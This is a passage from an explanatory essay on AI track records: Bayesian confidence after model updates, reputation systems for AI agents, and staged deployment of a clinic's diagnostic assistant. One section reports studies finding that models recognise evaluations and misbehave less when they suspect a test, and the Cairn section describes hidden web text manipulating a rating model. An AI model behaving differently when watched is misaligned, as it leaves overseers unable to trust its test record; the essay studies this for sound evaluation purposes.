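To apply Bayes' theorem, we multiply the weight of each possibility by the probability of seeing 300 clean cases if that possibility were true. The first possibility keeps 97 per cent of its weight and falls from 0.70 to 0.679. The second keeps 4.9 per cent and falls from 0.20 to 0.010. The third stays at 0.10. Confidence in the new version is therefore 0.679/(0.679 + 0.010 + 0.100), or 86 per cent, compared with 98.8 per cent for the old version the day before the update.

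With n_A clean cases on the old version and n_B on the new one, the general formula is

m(1 − ε)^(n_A + n_B) / [m(1 − ε)^(n_A + n_B) + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^(n_A + n_B) + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^(n_B)], where m = φ + θ − 1.

As before, ε is the engineering goal (1 in 10,000), θ is the degree of belief that the old version meets it (0.8), and p is the failure rate in the claim under test (1 per cent). The formula assumes that the lowest possible failure rate is zero, and it applies only if φ is greater than 1 − θ. Otherwise, the guaranteed confidence is zero. The table gives the results for the clinic after its 300 cases.

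| Belief that the update is no worse | Confidence just after the update | Clean new cases needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.8% | 0 |
| 99% | 97.5% | 0 |
| 95% | 92.4% | 45 |
| 90% | 86.1% | 113 |
| 80% | 73.5% | 194 |

An evaluator who is certain that the update did no harm can carry the 300 cases over. One who is only 80 per cent sure of that needs more new cases under this method than if they had ignored the old record. An evaluator who ignored the old record but was 80 per cent sure that the new version met the 1 in 10,000 goal would need only 157. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern with driverless cars. Suppose a company had driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars matched human drivers. After a change, it would need no more miles if it were certain that the change did no harm, about 19 million more if it were 99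 per cent sure, and 170 million more if it were 80 per cent sure.

Salako and colleagues explain that the comparison is unfair to the old record, because the evaluator who starts afresh has a strong belief about the new version itself, while the other has only a belief about how it compares with the old one. They also worked out what happens when an assessor holds the 80 per cent belief about both versions. For an evaluator who is 90 per cent sure of the update, their formula gives 109 new cases, 48 fewer than the 157 the clinic would need without the 300 old cases.

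A longer record would not have helped much. With φ at 90 per cent, confidence just after the update peaks at 86.8 per cent when the old version has about 530 clean cases, and falls to 72 per cent after 10,000. It falls because a longer clean record makes the evaluator surer that the old version was superb, and the stated beliefs allow the harmful updates to be the ones that replaced superb versions.

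### What the evaluator has to believe about the update

That decline disappears under a stronger belief, which Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, call unconditional improvement. The assessor must be 90 per cent sure that the new version is no worse *whatever* the old version's failure rate turns out to be. Good results from the old version can then only help. As they accumulate without limit, the guaranteed confidence in the new version approaches

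φ(1 − ε)^(n_B) / [φ(1 − ε)^(n_B) + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^(n_B)].

Before any new cases, this equals φ, so the old record can never make the evaluator more confident in the new version than they were that the update did no harm. At 90 per cent, the clinic would need 76 clean cases on the new version even if the old one had handled a million.

What it is reasonable to believe about a new version depends on the kind of change. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor to an existing system. The combined system fails only on cases where the old system would also have failed, so the improvement holds however good the old system was. At the clinic, such a monitor could be a fixed program that sends any patient with a listed warning sign to a doctor. Removing known defects can also justify believing that a system has improved, although repairs sometimes introduce new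 faults.

When a new system was built by better methods than the one it replaces, this supports only the belief that systems built that way are usually better. This particular replacement may still be worse, through bad luck in building it or good luck in building the old one. This seems to apply to a new language model, which may score higher on most benchmarks and still do worse than its predecessor on the clinic's patients.

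An evaluator should base φ on experience with similar changes, mainly on how often they did harm. Gathering that experience takes a lot of work. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one update in ten makes the assistant worse, the evaluator would need to see 29 harmless updates in a row, and would have to compare the old and new versions each time to confirm that the update did no harm.

The clinic can test a new version of a diagnostic assistant without waiting for new patients, because it still has the notes and established diagnoses for its 300 patients. It can run the new version on all of them and score the answers. If the new version made no errors, that would be direct evidence about it, and the evaluator wouldn't have to rely on a belief about what the update changed. The evaluator would have to make sure that the supplier hadn't trained the new version on those cases, and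 that the notes didn't still contain the old assistant's suggestions. This method works less well for an AI agent that takes actions, because if the new version acted differently from the old one, it would have faced different situations from those in the log.

The same mathematics applies to a change of setting. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a driverless car that has driven in a city through the winter and will now drive there in summer. The software stays the same, and they leave updates to later work. In their example, adverse situations such as rain or poor visibility make up 14 per cent of winter driving and 9 per cent of summer driving, which supports a 90 per cent belief that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios can then replace about 120 summer scenarios as evidence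 that the car fails in at most one scenario in 1,000.

Moving the clinic's assistant to a practice with fewer rare illnesses would be a similar case. But the argument assumes that the assessor knows which situations are hard for the system. It is reasonable to guess that rain is hard for a car with cameras, while doctors' ideas about difficult patients are a less reliable guide to the assistant's failures.

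### Changes under the same name

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) showed that a system can also change without its users knowing. The paper compared the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. When asked whether numbers were prime, the March version was right 84 per cent of the time and the June version 51 per cent.

Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that the paper's first edition had tested only prime numbers. When they tried composite ones, the March version called nearly all of them prime and the June version nearly none. Neither version could do the task, and they differed only in which answer they guessed. The finding still matters for a track record, because a hospital or business that relied on GPT-4's answers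 would have seen them change, even though both versions were guessing.

AI companies later reported examples themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. Anthropic (2025), in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, described faults in the systems that serve its Claude models, which made some answers worse that August and September. One fault sent requests to servers configured for another purpose. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16 per cent in the worst hour. Customers who had recorded the model's exact version would have seen no change in it. An evaluator can catch this kind of fault by running a fixed set of old cases every week and checking whether the answers change.

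Announced replacements also come quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and planned to remove it from ChatGPT about six months later, in October. If the clinic checks 50 cases a month, its 300 cases also took six months. Checking the 2,995 clean cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 would take five years, and the clinic might use ten models in that time. With φ at 90 per cent, checking the 113 new cases needed after each replacement would take more than two months.

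AI companies often let business customers keep using a specific version of a model after the public has lost access to it. A clinic that chooses a product partly for this reason has more time to build up a record of the model's performance, but it stays on an older model that may make errors a newer one would avoid.

### Models that recognise a test

Even when a system hasn't changed, its record can mislead if it behaves differently while being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for human judges. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models were distinguishing test settings from real use more often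 than before.

There is some evidence that models act on the difference between tests and real use, as well as recognising it when asked. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, studied OpenAI models in situations that tempted them to hide something from their users. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be under test. The researchers found that this awareness reduced the hidden misbehaviour and that its absence increased it.

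These studies give a reason to doubt that good behaviour in tests of honesty or safety will carry over fully to ordinary use. They don't measure how any model behaves when nobody is looking, since the researchers observed every transcript, and the second study used situations designed to provoke misconduct. They are therefore weak evidence that a diagnostic assistant would read notes less carefully when no one will check. A model might also treat an ordinary request as a test, which would make its behaviour in use closer to its record.

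Adding test cases doesn't settle how often a system fails in real use if the system can recognise tests. Suppose that it never fails when it recognises a test, and that it mistakes a fraction r of test cases for real ones, on which it fails as often as it would in real use. The failure rate in testing is then r times the real one. If 300 tests without a failure show that the rate in testing is below 1 per cent, and r is one in ten, they show only that the real rate is below 10 per cent. Showing that the real rate is below 1 per cent would take about 3,000 tests without a failure. If the system recognises every test, r is zero, and no number of tests gives any information about real use. The evaluator usually doesn't know r, and can't learn it from a run of successes.

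More realistic tests raise r, so they are more useful than additional tests of a kind the system already recognises. Scoring real work after the fact is better still. The clinic's record has this advantage because its 300 cases were real patients, and the assistant would not have been able to tell from a patient's notes whether anyone was going to check its work.

The clinic knows least about the patients it never followed up. Suppose the assistant handled 1,000 patients and doctors later established the true diagnosis for 300, mostly people who came back or went on to hospital. Some of the other 700 recovered, and some may have gone elsewhere because the diagnosis was wrong. The evaluator could choose 60 of the 700 at random and find out what happened to them. If the assistant had made no serious errors with those 60, the rate among the 700 would be below about 5 per cent. That bound is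 looser than the one for the 300, but it would be the clinic's first evidence about the rest.

### Standing inherited from a family or developer

A new model has no record of its own, and its developer will usually want customers to give it credit for its predecessors' records. Engineers have tried for decades to do this formally. Littlewood and Wright (1996), in *Reliability Prediction of a Software Product Using Testing Data from other Products*, examined how test results from one program or setting might help predict the reliability of another. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, note that arguments from older systems have long been common for purely mechanical equipment but are harder to make for software. Similar pumps wear out in similar ways, but software fails because of design mistakes, which can differ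 between two products from the same company.

Language models from one developer have a lot in common, including much of their training data and the tests they must pass before release. OpenAI's experience suggests that these similarities make an older model's record useful for judging its successor, since the company's simulations forecast GPT-5.4's misbehaviour no better on average than the previous model's rates did. An assessor could reasonably start from the predecessor's figures. Faults carry over too, so given the shared errors that Kim and colleagues found, a hospital that replaced one model with the next might keep missing the same patients.

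An assessor can reasonably use a new model's inherited standing to set their starting belief about it. If the developer's good history justified raising the belief that the model meets the 1 in 10,000 goal from 20 to 80 per cent, the clinic would need 157 clean cases instead of 436.

A developer's success with earlier models rarely justifies an 80 per cent belief that its next model will fail less than once in 10,000 cases. If its last three models all met that goal, Laplace's rule gives a 4/5 chance that the next one will too. But showing with 95 per cent confidence that a single model meets the goal takes about 30,000 cases without a failure. If each earlier model had 300 such cases, they would show only that its failure rate was probably below 1 per cent.

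The evaluator also needs to know about all the developer's releases. Three successes are weaker evidence if the developer withdrew two other models after complaints and no longer mentions them. A developer can also distance itself from a bad record by releasing its next model under a new name, much as an AI agent can abandon an old identity.

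## Public reputation systems for AI agents

The clinic's 300 cases are in its own files, so a second clinic considering the same assistant has to build its own record. A reputation system pools such records. The need is greater among AI agents that sell services online or hire one another, because two of them may deal with each other only once.

### From separate records to a shared score

Turning separate records into a reputation requires deciding what counts as one agent, collecting reports about it, checking them, and combining them into a score that others can use to decide which agents to trust with work. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a working system that does most of this. An AI agent looks up a website, a tool or another agent in Cairn before using it, and posts a rating afterwards.

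Cairn treats trivial variants of a web address as the same address, so that ratings of one service stay in one entry. Each rating runs from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless) and usually includes written reasons. Its weight is 1 if the rater used the service and 0.5 if the rater only inspected it. A small AI model can write the rating automatically after each use. Hidden text on a web page could manipulate that model into awarding full marks, so the scoring guide gives a zero to any content that contains instructions to the model. Cairn relies mainly on its arithmetic to limit the damage a dishonest rater can do.

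### The Beta formula, with old ratings fading

The arithmetic descends from the Beta reputation system, which Jøsang and Ismail published in 2002. It uses the same updating that gave Laplace's rule for the clinic. Two counters start at 1, good ratings add to α and bad ones to β, and a rating s with weight w adds to both:

α = 1 + Σ w s,  β = 1 + Σ w (1 − s),  average = α / (α + β).

Old ratings should count for less, because the agent may have changed. Jøsang and Ismail multiplied the i-th oldest of n ratings by λ^(n−i), where λ is a little below 1. Older ratings therefore lose weight only when new ones arrive, and an agent that nobody rates keeps its score indefinitely. Cairn instead halves a rating's weight every three days, so a rating that is t days old counts for 2^(−t/3) of its original weight.

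Cairn also pulls thin records towards the middle. If N is the total weight of the ratings after this fading, then

confidence c = N / (N + 3),  score = c × average + (1 − c) × 0.5.

The table applies the formula to a newcomer and to an established agent with 300 current ratings, 285 of them perfect and 15 zero.

| Agent | N | Average | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer, no ratings | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
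| Newcomer, one rating of 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Newcomer, three ratings of 1 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Established agent | 300 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Established agent, two weeks without ratings | 12 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Established agent, 30 days without ratings | 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.51 |

After an idle month, the established agent ranks below a newcomer with three fresh ratings. Discounting old ratings this quickly suits websites, which can break overnight, but it makes rare failures almost impossible to rule out. An agent that receives ten ratings a day never has more than about 43 ratings' worth of evidence, however long it operates. Even if every rating were perfect, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of about 7 per cent on its failure rate. The clinic's assistant, with 50 checked cases a month, would never have more than about seven ratings' worth.

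### When raters lie

Chard and colleagues tested the formula in a simulation where agents chose one another for tasks, saw whether the work was right, and posted ratings. Some agents always gave wrong answers. "Slanderers" also rated everyone else zero, and colluders served and praised only their own group. When raters were honest, unreliable agents' scores ended up within 0.017, on average, of how often those agents were right.

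The system coped with slander as long as the slanderers were a minority. As they approached half of the population, it went from condemning almost no honest agents to condemning nearly all of them. Colluding groups also abruptly began to escape detection once they stopped being a minority. This is a serious weakness in a market where one person can create a thousand raters. The system did better against agents that behaved well for a while and then turned bad, catching 95 per cent of them before the simulation ended.

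How the agents used the scores mattered as much as how the system calculated them. When they picked partners at random, they identified the agents that always answered wrongly with an F1 of 1.00. F1 combines the share of culprits found with the share of accusations that are correct. It was 0.94 when they favoured partners with higher scores, but fell to 0.07 when they refused to deal with any agent whose score was below 0.5 or whose confidence was below 0.2. The refused agents got no work, so they received none of the ratings that would have shown whether they were reliable. Applied literally, this rule would also exclude every newcomer, since newcomers start with zero confidence.

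Searches for a service by task are also less likely to find entries with mostly bad ratings. On Cairn's real data, the right entry appeared among the first five results only 34 per cent of the time for these entries, compared with 72 per cent for most entries. An agent that finds no warning about a tool may have missed one that exists.

Cairn's developers also used it to rate 5,000 active agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, by having an AI judge mark three comments from each. The marks had almost no correlation (0.02) with karma, Moltbook's popularity score. The median karma was 117 for agents with low marks and 116 for those with high marks, which is good evidence that karma doesn't measure what the judge measured. It is less clear whether the judge measured quality. A second AI model largely agreed with it (a correlation of 0.85), but Kim and colleagues found that models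 share errors, so this agreement is weaker support than it looks.

### Separate records for separate kinds of work

A single score can hide what an agent is good at. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes giving each agent a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work. A card records how often and how recently the agent succeeded, and how rigorously somebody checked the result.

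In one example, a client needs a security audit of a program that controls $10 million. Agent α has done 500 debugging tasks with 92 per cent success, and ten security tasks that only an automated scanner checked. Agent β has done 50 debugging tasks and 30 security tasks, and human experts judged 85 per cent of the security tasks successful. A single score would probably favour α, but the cards favour β because the system ignores debugging and gives little weight to the scanner's checks. The system could still let α take the job if α put down a large deposit.

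The proposal has not been tested in experiments, and splitting the record reduces α's 510 tasks to ten weak ones. The evidence for β is also limited. With about 26 successes in 30, its true success rate could be anywhere between 69 and 96 per cent, so β, the better candidate, might still fail three audits in ten.

Tomašev and colleagues describe how an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, a problem the cards partly address. They suggest replacing the single score with a portfolio of signed credentials, each covering one skill, so that a client who wants a legal translation can ask for evidence of that skill. The value of a credential depends on the reliability of its issuer, and Chishti and colleagues warn that agents and verifiers may collude. They propose assigning verifiers at random and having independent verifiers repeat important checks.

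### Evidence of ability and a reason to behave

A reputation can help a customer predict how well an agent will work, and it can give whoever controls the agent a reason to behave. A pocket calculator's record is excellent evidence about its next sum, even though reputation gives the calculator no incentive. A swindler may have a spotless record and a strong reason to protect it, until the amount of money available to steal is worth more than the reputation.

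In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model an agent whose reputation has a level (how good its ratings are) and a maturity (how much evidence supports them). Both bring in business. In each period, the agent can work honestly for a fee, or steal part of what customers have entrusted to it and start again with a poor reputation.

Suppose an agent's good reputation brings it $1,000 of customers' money to handle each week. It charges a 6 per cent fee but could steal 70 per cent of the money. It values next week's income at 90 per cent of this week's, so an endless run of $60 weekly fees is worth 60/(1 − 0.9) = $600 today. Theft brings in $700. Starting again as a newcomer costs $50, and the agent then handles only $10 a week, which is worth about $5 in future fees. Theft is therefore worth about $655, more than the $600 from staying honest.

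An agent entrusted with only $200 a week would stay honest, because its future fees are worth $120 and theft only about $95. In general, theft pays if

θv − κ + βf v₀/(1 − β) > f v/(1 − β),

where v is the money the agent handles, v₀ the money it would handle as a newcomer, f the fee, θ the share it could steal, β the weight on next week's income and κ the cost of starting again. If θ is greater than f/(1 − β), as it is here (0.7 against 0.6), each further dollar entrusted to the agent makes theft more attractive. A better reputation then makes the agent more dangerous. If the agent were more patient and β were 0.95, its future fees would be worth $1,200 and it would stay honest at every size.

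| Cost of starting again | Theft pays once the agent handles |
|---|---|
| $0 | any amount |
| $50 | more than about $446 a week |
| $100 | more than about $946 a week |
| $106 | never, up to $1,000 a week |

The formula assumes that reputations change very slowly, and Gatta and colleagues find that it becomes less accurate as reputations change faster. They have not tested the model on a real market. The model also assumes that the agent behaves like a calculating owner, so it applies better to the person who collects the money than to the language model doing the work.

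An agent that starts again must win back customers as well as pay for a new name. A thief may not need a new name, because if a victim's complaint counted as one more rating of zero in Cairn's formula, the established agent's score would fall only from 0.943 to 0.940. In the model's numerical solutions, theft was generally profitable in fewer situations when a thief had to start afresh than when it kept its old record with a bad mark added.

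A deposit that the agent forfeits if it steals can help. In the example, a deposit of 10 per cent of the money handled, costing the agent 3 per cent a week in lost use, makes honest work worth $570 and theft about $555. But it also makes honest work less profitable, so honest agents in the model spend the same or less on quality.

### Cheap names

Gatta and colleagues build on Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), a study of what happens when people can change their names online. Friedman and Resnick argued that cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they have earned a good reputation. This hurts honest newcomers, who look the same as cheats returning under new names. An entry fee would let others trust newcomers sooner, but would keep out those who can't afford it.

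Cairn's formula involves the same choice. An agent with a score of 0.2 can register again under a new name and return to 0.5, so any agent below 0.5 gains by doing this if its customers look only at the score. Starting newcomers at zero would remove the gain, but it would also make an honest newcomer look as bad as a proven cheat. Cairn instead publishes the confidence beside the score, which shows that a newcomer's 0.5 isn't based on any evidence, but each customer still has to decide how to treat newcomers.

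### Half a million ratings on a public ledger

The largest public attempt at agent reputation is ERC-8004, a standard for blockchains (public ledgers that no single company controls). It launched on the main Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026. It defines separate registries for agents' identities, feedback about them and checks on their work. It doesn't set a formula for combining the feedback, so two marketplaces can calculate different scores from the same entries.

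In an updated version of *Web3 × AI Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains up to 1 September 2026, from at most 321,100 addresses. An address is an account on a blockchain, and one person can open as many as they like. On BNB Chain, which had the most registrations, 264,877 addresses registered an average of about 1.2 agents each. Shen and colleagues think this pattern fits people who open accounts in bulk in the hope of free tokens. On Avalanche, 54 addresses registered an average of about 33 agents each.

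The feedback registry had 505,567 entries, nearly as many as there were registrations, but they came from only 21,872 addresses, an average of 23 each. About nine-tenths of the entries were on one blockchain, Base. On BNB Chain, 108 addresses wrote 29,626 entries, and one address wrote all the feedback on the Gnosis blockchain.

Such concentration could have an innocent explanation, such as a marketplace posting its customers' ratings from one address. But an entry shows only that some address wrote something about some agent. It is evidence of the agent's quality only if it comes from someone independent of the owner who has used the agent and can tell whether its work was right. Like Goldman's clones, a rater who would praise the agent regardless of its work adds no evidence, however many entries they write.

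Past entries in the ledger are hard to alter, whether they are false praise or honest complaints. An agent's identity is also a token that its owner can sell along with its feedback, so a buyer could acquire a good reputation without earning it.

The sums involved are mostly tiny so far. In one channel for payments between agents on Base, Shen and colleagues found a median payment of about a tenth of a cent. Monthly payments fell from 240,098 in March 2026 to 1,098 in August. An agent could collect thousands of honest ratings for such small jobs and then use them to win one large contract. Weighting each rating by the value of the job would make this strategy more expensive. Shen and colleagues recommend making it harder to create identities and ratings, for example by requiring a deposit for registration or proof that a rater is a distinct person.

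### Whose reputation it should be

A name in a registry may refer to several things. An agent combines a model, made by a developer, with instructions and tools chosen by an operator, the person or company that runs the agent. The reputation could attach to any of these, and the results would differ.

| Carrier | Value as evidence | Value as an incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Closest match to the work that customers rated, until the operator changes the model or tools | Weak if a new name is cheap |
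| Operator | Mixed, because one operator may run good and bad agents | Strong if the operator is legally identifiable |
| Model | Pools many users' experience, but results vary with instructions and tools | None for the model itself |
| Developer | Indirect for any one new model | Strong for a company that depends on future sales |

No single identity works well for both evidence and incentives. A sensible record would name the exact model version and set-up, so that past results are evidence about the system being judged, and an accountable person or company, so that someone has a reason to protect the reputation. Gatta and colleagues point out that ERC-8004 gives an agent a lasting identity on the ledger but doesn't tie it to anyone a cheated customer could pursue.

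Reputation systems also need to assign blame carefully, because an agent that does exactly what a dishonest customer asks may earn bad ratings from the people it harms. Tomašev and colleagues want audits to separate an agent's own failures from malicious instructions, and expect reputable agents to question or refuse suspicious requests. That would require a reputation system to hold records on customers too.

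### Records of honesty, and when to start them

Customer ratings are a poor way to tell whether a system flatters its users or favours its maker, because flattered users may well be satisfied. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes an open set of tests for such qualities, with regular public rankings. One test would give a model two versions of a dispute that differ only in which company holds which position, and check whether the verdict shifts towards the model's developer. Another would vary what the user seems to believe. Others would score the model's probability estimates, or extract every claim a careful reader could take from an answer and check each against sources.

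Forethought expects few people to consult the rankings directly, and intends them for journalists and others whose opinions spread. The rankings would also give developers a target to train towards, which is useful only while the tests still measure honesty. Forethought therefore proposes changing the methods from time to time, so that developers can't simply train for the test.

A companion proposal would track the reliability of public figures and organisations, which could include AI companies and their claims about their own products. Software would collect past statements, sort them into facts, predictions and promises, and score each kind separately by topic. Speakers could raise their scores by making only safe statements or deleting old ones, so the tracker would also record who says interesting things and who deletes statements. Forethought estimates that assessing one person would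 cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars. Persuading people to trust the tracker may be harder than building it, especially because those who score badly have a strong reason to attack it.

Lukas Finnveden argues in *Project ideas* for starting such work early because trust takes a long time to build. An institution that people will need to rely on years from now should start its record immediately. It may also be easier to agree on how to judge AI advice before anyone knows which side it will take on controversial questions. Afterwards, people who dislike the answers will have a reason to deny that the method is reliable.

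Finnveden adds that whoever fills a niche first may keep a semi-permanent advantage over competitors. That helps if the first entrant is good, but it could equally protect a mediocre one. Starting early does little for any particular model's record, because the developer may replace the model within months. It does more for the organisation that keeps the scores, because its methods and history of fair marking can outlast those models.

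## Widening an AI system's use as evidence accumulates

A clinic can decide how far to trust its assistant in stages, letting it do a little at first and more if that goes well. This limits the harm from a mistake while the record is still short.

### Four stages and the rules between them

In a *silent trial*, the assistant runs on real patients but nobody treating them sees its answers, so the assistant and the doctors cannot affect each other's accuracy. The answers have more effect in each of three further stages.

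| Stage | What happens to the assistant's answer | What the evaluator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | The evaluator scores it, and doctors never see it | How often the assistant errs, and whether doctors err on the same patients |
| Every output checked | A doctor reads it before deciding | How doctors use it, and which of its mistakes they miss |
| Use within limits | It takes effect unchecked, for stated kinds of patient and up to a stated number | What happens to patients when nobody steps in, if someone follows them up |
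| Wider use | It takes effect for most patients | Rare failures and gradual changes, through continued checks |

The clinic should write down the rules for moving between stages before it sees any results. For example, the assistant might move up a stage after 300 cases without a serious error, all with one version of the software and one kind of patient. It might return to full checking after any serious error, a new version or a new kind of patient.

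A strict rule for returning to narrower use will sometimes restrict a good assistant. One that makes a serious error with one patient in 1,000 has a 26 per cent chance of making at least one within 300 cases. The opposite mistake is to let the assistant try again until it passes. If an assistant makes a serious error with one patient in 100, and the clinic gives it ten attempts at 300 cases without one and ignores the failures, it has a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once.

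A falling number of corrections is a poor reason to widen an AI system's use. Zhao and colleagues studied the equivalent for driverless cars, how often a human driver takes over. They consider the trend useful for planning tests but reject it as a basis for safety decisions. At the clinic, doctors might correct the assistant less often because it has improved, or because they have stopped reading its answers carefully.

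The assistant can be at different stages for different kinds of patients. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing machine-learning components in cars, keeps a separate estimate of failure for each driving situation and updates it as evidence about that situation arrives. A clinic that did this could let the assistant handle common infections alone while doctors still checked every suspected cancer.

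### How many unchecked cases the record allows

After 300 cases without a serious error, the upper bound on the assistant's failure rate is 1 per cent. A cautious evaluator might plan as though the true rate were that high. If the clinic will accept an average of T harmful outcomes, and a serious error leads to that harm with probability h, the number of cases it can leave unchecked is

T / (0.01 × h).

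The clinic has to choose T itself, and the answer depends heavily on the harm. The figures below are invented.

| Harm | Chance that a serious error causes it | Average number the clinic accepts | Unchecked cases allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed treatment | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Permanent injury | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 | 50 |
| Death | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 |

The smallest number sets the limit, so this clinic could leave only five patients unchecked. The calculation overstates the harm the assistant would add, because it includes harm that a doctor would also have caused. If doctors working alone made serious errors on 1 per cent of the same patients, handing the work over to the assistant would not increase the expected harm, even if its error rate were at the upper bound.

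### Confidence bootstrapping

Widening use five patients at a time is slow. Peter Bishop and colleagues have proposed a faster method for driverless cars, called *confidence bootstrapping*. As Salako and Muhammad summarise it, an operator uses conservative Bayesian inference to find a lower limit on the chance that the system will run without failure over a finite future period, the "confidence horizon". The operator then runs the system for that period. If it doesn't fail, the operator repeats the calculation with the longer record, which supports a longer horizon.

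The clinic's evaluator can do the same kind of calculation. Suppose that, before the 300 cases, the evaluator was 80 per cent sure that the assistant fails at most once in 10,000 cases. After n clean cases, the chance that the next m are also clean is at least the smallest value, over all failure rates x above 1 in 10,000, of

[0.8(1 − 0.0001)^(n+m) + 0.2(1 − x)^(n+m)] / [0.8(1 − 0.0001)^n + 0.2(1 − x)^n].

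After 300 clean cases, the least favourable value of x, the failure rate, is about 3 in 1,000. An assistant with a much higher rate, such as one in ten, would almost certainly have failed already, and one with a much lower rate, such as one in 5,000, would be unlikely to fail soon. If the clinic wants to be at least 95 per cent sure of no serious error before its next review, it can extend the assistant's use as follows.

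| Clean cases so far | Further cases before the next review |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 70 |
| 300 | 158 |
| 458 | 203 |
| 661 | 246 |

The evaluator can't begin without a record, because the guaranteed confidence is below 80 per cent. As the record grows, the horizon grows more slowly and can never exceed 512 cases, since even an assistant that met the 1 in 10,000 goal would have a 5 per cent chance of failing within that many cases.

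The jump from five cases to 158 comes partly from the evaluator's prior belief and partly from a change in the question. The table above limits average harm, including deaths, while this one limits only the chance of any serious error. An evaluator who couldn't justify the 80 per cent belief would have a much shorter horizon.

The clinic also has to find out what happened to all 158 patients before it counts their cases as free of errors. If a wrong diagnosis takes three months to discover, the clinic has to wait three months before extending the assistant's use again.

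### When doctors choose what to check

Once the assistant works without full checking, doctors will tend to check the answers that look doubtful. That is a good use of their time, but it makes the record a biased measure of the assistant's error rate. Suppose the assistant makes 30 mistakes in 1,000 patients. Doctors check the 200 answers that look most doubtful and find 20 mistakes, but miss the ten among the other 800. The error rate in the checked cases is 10 per cent, and dividing the known mistakes by all 1,000 patients gives 2 per cent. The evaluator could not work out the true rate, 3 per cent, from this record.

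The clinic can correct this by checking some of the other 800 at random. If it checks one in ten, it does 80 extra checks and counts each mistake it finds as ten. On average it will find one, which gives the right total of 30. But about 35 per cent of the time it will find none, and the estimate will again be 2 per cent. To show that serious errors affect fewer than 1 per cent of the patients whom doctors would otherwise leave unchecked, the clinic needs 300 random checks that find no serious error. At one in ten, that takes 3,000 such patients, and if each check takes a doctor 20 minutes, the checks take 100 hours.

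Sparse checking is also slow to catch a sudden change. If an update caused the assistant to make serious errors on 2 per cent of these patients, a clinic checking one in ten would see about 500 patients, and ten serious errors, before a random check found one. Checking half would catch the problem after about 100 patients and two errors. A sensible clinic would check more after every update and reduce the checks as results came in.

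The patients to be checked must be chosen at random, and the checking doctor should reach a diagnosis before seeing the AI assistant's. If doctors are allowed to skip random checks on busy days, they will probably skip the complicated patients.

### The driverless-car record

Driverless taxis are the most complete public example of widening an AI system's use in stages. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, tested its cars with human supervisors, then removed the supervisors one city at a time. Its cars drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024. Driverless operation followed in San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles in total up to June 2026 and compares its crashes with those of human drivers on the same kinds of street.

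| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The figures for ordinary injuries rest on a long record of roughly 180 Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. The serious-injury figure comes from only about three crashes, against 58 expected, but the gap is so large that luck cannot explain it. Even if the cars were lucky and nine crashes would be more typical, that would still be about 85 per cent fewer than expected from human drivers.

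Waymo produced these numbers itself, using methods its researchers published in peer-reviewed journals. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, is one of these papers and compares eleven types of crash. The main difficulty is that Waymo must report very minor collisions, while human drivers often don't report crashes to the police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this, using a national estimate of underreporting that may not fit each city.

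*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers. The researchers read the official reports of Waymo crashes up to the end of 2024 and counted those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which was 68 per cent lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06.

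The study is a preprint and acknowledges that its judgements about the reports were subjective. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the difference. In Austin the rate was 3 per cent higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes.

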